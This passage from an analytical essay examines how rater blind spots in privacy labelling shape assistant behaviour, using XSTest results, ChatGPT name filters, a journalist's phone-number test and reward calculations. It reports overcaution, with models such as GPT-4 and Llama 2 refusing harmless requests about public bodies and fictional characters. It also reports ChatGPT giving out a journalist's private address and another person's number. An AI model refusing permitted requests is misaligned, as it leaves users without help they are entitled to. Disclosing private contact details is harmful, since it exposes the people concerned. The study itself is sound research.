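Raters who know exactly how the assistant behaves are an exception. If they knew that it gave out only advertised numbers, they could correctly approve every number. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The raters would also have to revise their beliefs whenever training changed the assistant, but a reward model fitted to their earlier labels would stay the same.

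A developer could instead account for the raters' limited view in the calculation. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. It led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those three results to luck. The method also requires the developer to know what the raters believe about things they cannot see.

### A thousand answers with contact details

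The harm these labels do depends on how many of the details are real. The earlier extraction studies give very different shares, about 86% for GPT-3.5 under attack and about 2% for a smaller model. The studies counted different things, so the shares are useful as extremes rather than estimates.

Take 1,000 answers with one contact detail each, and suppose for now that a real detail is a violation and an invented one is not. A rater who cannot tell them apart might flag everything, nothing, or half the answers at random:

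| Rater's habit | False alarms at 86% real | Misses at 86% real | False alarms at 2% real | Misses at 2% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 140 | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| Flag none | 0 | 860 | 0 | 20 |
| Flag half at random | 70 | 430 | 490 | 10 |

A rater who flags every answer labels 860 answers correctly in one case and 20 in the other. The random rater makes 500 mistakes in both cases.

Which habit is better also depends on how bad each mistake is. If s is the share of real details, flagging everything does less harm than flagging nothing when

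cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − s) / s

If 86% of the numbers are private, flagging them all is worthwhile as long as exposing a private number is more than about a sixth as bad as withholding a harmless one. If only 2% are private, exposing one has to be more than 49 times as bad. Someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should therefore flag every number in the first case and none in the second.

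But not every real detail is private. In the GPT-2 study, half of the memorized passages with contact details were about businesses. If half of the real details here are also business numbers, flagging every detail when 86% are real produces 570 false alarms instead of 140.

The 2% share, by contrast, is a lower bound, because Makhlouf and colleagues checked only for Enron contact details. An invented phone number can also belong to someone. If the 980 unmatched details were all invented phone numbers, and 37% of them reached a subscriber, as in the Montana example, about 364 would be somebody's number. A rater who flagged nothing would then miss about 384 answers that could expose or disturb someone, instead of 20.

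### Refusals that follow the form of a request

Assistants trained on labels like these would probably react to what a request or an answer looks like. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests something close to this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Twenty-five ask for information about public figures and institutions, such as Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth, and another 25 ask for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

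OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused two of the 25 public prompts and 13 of the 25 fictional ones. It would not give email addresses for Britain's National Health Service or Samsung's customer service. Meta's Llama 2 refused to say where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models are too sensitive to certain words, probably because those words appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training. They could not check this for Llama 2 because its training data is not public.

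These refusals fit the argument about labels but don't prove it, because an instruction can also produce such refusals without any new labels. Without changing its training, the researchers ran a model from the French company Mistral with and without a general safety instruction. The model refused none of the 50 privacy prompts when it had no instruction, but fully or partly refused 12 of the 25 fictional ones when it had one.

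Anyone can tell that James Bond is fictional. His status is part of x, so raters could easily have labelled such a refusal as a mistake. The formal argument concerns distinctions that raters cannot make, so it does not cover a model that misses this one and still refuses.

This may help explain why recent models do much better. In August 2026, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between one and seven of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (0.4% to 2.8%), according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Even if all seven were among the 50 privacy prompts, the refusal rate on those would be 14%, compared with 30% for GPT-4 in 2023. The prompts have been public for three years, so developers may also have trained on them. The improvement is weak evidence of how models handle a request for an unknown dentist's number, because the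 text doesn't show whether the dentist is real.

Name filters are an extreme case of relying on form. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error message and ended the conversation, according to *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024). *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims.

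The block applied to the name regardless of context, so it affected every David Mayer. It probably had nothing to do with raters. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a fixed filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user, and Willison notes that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's service for software developers. If the model had learned to avoid the names, it would probably have avoided them there too.

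The reason for the filter is less certain. The journalist Benj Edwards wrote that it dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and was meant to stop false statements about people. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation, and Edwards defended his reporting in the comments.

### One phone number, five assistants

In May 2026, the Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak asked five assistants for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him his old address and a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia (Novak, 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). Both seemed to come from a public-records request he had sent to a US agency in 2016. When he asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave him the number of someone else with the same name.

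Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give the number. Only Grok pointed out that he was asking about himself. Perplexity still gave his user name on the messaging service Signal, and Gemini suggested two email addresses that he has made public. When he gave the assistants a number that he hands out freely and asked whose it was, only Gemini told him.

Perplexity's answers seem to follow a rule about what a detail looks like, because a Signal name lets strangers contact Novak just as a phone number does but doesn't look like a phone number. Gemini's answers may be based on which details Novak had published, or they may come from a rule that covers requests for a person's number but not requests for a number's owner.

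This was one journalist's informal test, and the assistants differ in their instructions and search tools as well as their training. ChatGPT apparently found the number by searching, so its answer may reflect how OpenAI wants search to work more than raters' labels. The refusals, the name filters and the XSTest results are consistent with training on the form of the text, but none shows that labels caused the behaviour.

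A better test would use many volunteers, half with an advertised phone number and half with a private one, and word every request the same way. An assistant that had learned only from the form of answers would treat both groups alike. One that gave out mainly the advertised numbers would be using information about h, and the researchers could then try to find out which part of its training taught it to do this.

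### Other ways to label

A developer could tell raters to treat every detail that looks like someone's private information as a violation. The rule would be quick to apply and would protect strangers whose numbers a model produces by accident. It is defensible for home addresses, where exposure can be dangerous and few users have a good reason to ask. Röttger and colleagues likewise accept that a developer may reasonably tolerate some needless refusals in exchange for safety.

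But the rule still contains the word "private", and a rater has to judge from appearances whether a number is private. Gemini presented Daniel Abraham's number as a company helpline, so a rater would have accepted it. The rater would mark N.'s number as a violation because it appears next to a personal name, even though it was advertised. If the developer removes the word "private" to avoid these errors, the assistant learns to withhold the phone numbers of hospitals and shops as well.

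An "unable to determine" label would stop raters from recording a guess as a fact. It would also show the developer how often raters cannot tell, and which kinds of answer are worth an expensive check. But the developer would still have to decide how to use these answers in training. In the earlier example of 200 phone numbers, a search confirmed that 63 were advertised and left the other 137 undetermined. If the developer drops those 137, the reward model trains on 63 harmless numbers and no violations, and will learn to treat phone numbers as acceptable. If the developer gives all 137 a middling score instead, private and invented numbers again get the same reward.

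Raters could also give separate labels for form, identity and truth. For N.'s phone number, they would record that the answer contains a contact detail, that it seems to single out one person, and that they do not know whether the number is right. Separate labels would distinguish N.'s number from one that a detective dials in a short story, which a single label may not do. They would also let the developer send doubtful accusations to a fact-checker and doubtful phone numbers to somebody who can search the training data.

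Separate labels help mainly when the developer acts on them separately instead of combining them into a single score. Suppose an answer loses one point for including a contact detail and another for describing an identifiable person. An answer that gives N.'s number then loses two points whether or not N. advertises the number, because the label that could have distinguished the two cases is blank.

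Invented people offer a way around the blank label, because whoever invents them decides what is public, private or false. Selvam and Ghosh (2025) show how this might work in *PANORAMA*. They generated 9,674 profiles with phone numbers, email addresses, jobs and medical details, and had an OpenAI model write 384,789 texts about or by these people, including social media posts, reviews and classified ads. The whole collection cost $280 to generate.

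They then trained a Mistral model on part of it and gave it the beginnings of texts to complete. The model closely reproduced 8.8% of the endings after training on one copy of each text, and 51.2% after training on 25 copies. A developer can therefore make a model memorize details whose exact origin is known, which is impossible for most details about N.

Selvam and Ghosh built the collection to study memorization. To use it to train assistants to protect privacy, a developer could mark half of the phone numbers as advertised and half as private, train a model on texts that make the difference clear, and then prompt it for the numbers. A program with access to h could reward the model for giving the advertised numbers and withholding the private ones. The program would have to supply the rewards directly, because a reward model trained on its outputs might go back to predicting the average.

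It is unclear whether an assistant would apply the lesson to real people, since it might learn to recognise the invented ones by their style and treat them differently. The collection is also entirely in English and contains no questions and answers.

The status of some details is also less certain than it seems. The model that wrote the texts sometimes made up social media names missing from the profiles, and the researchers could not rule out that some remain in the texts. They also don't report checking whether the generated phone numbers and email addresses belong to anyone. One of their sample profiles uses the name Karen Smith, which many real people have.

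Training on real answers best prepares a model for handling real people, and a developer could pay specialists to check a sample of those answers. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive, complete evaluations with many cheap, partial ones. If the true share of real details in the 1,000 answers above is 86%, checking 100 at random would usually give an estimate within about seven percentage points of it. The developer would then know whether flagging everything or flagging nothing is the smaller mistake. If the true share is 2%, the specialists would have a 12% chance of finding no real details.

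The specialists' verdicts could also serve as rewards. If they check a share c of the assistant's answers and the reward model scores the rest, the expected reward for an answer whose number has status h is

(1 − c) × s(x) + c × v(x, h)

With sceptical raters, s(x) is −1. If specialists check one answer in ten, an advertised number scores −0.8 on average and a private one −1.2. The checks create a difference between the two, but the assistant still does best by giving no number, which scores 0. With trusting raters, the averages are +0.64 and +0.24, so the assistant still does best by giving out both kinds of number. The checks don't change its best choice in either case because the many uninformed labels outweigh the few informed ones.

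The developer can avoid this by scoring unchecked phone numbers 0, the same as no number. An advertised number then earns +0.1 on average and a private one −0.3, so the assistant scores highest by giving only advertised numbers. The signal is weak, and training on it would need many more answers, but it rewards the right behavior.

That assumes the specialists can find out h. They can easily confirm an advertised number, but they would often have to guess about one that appears on no public page, just as the raters did.
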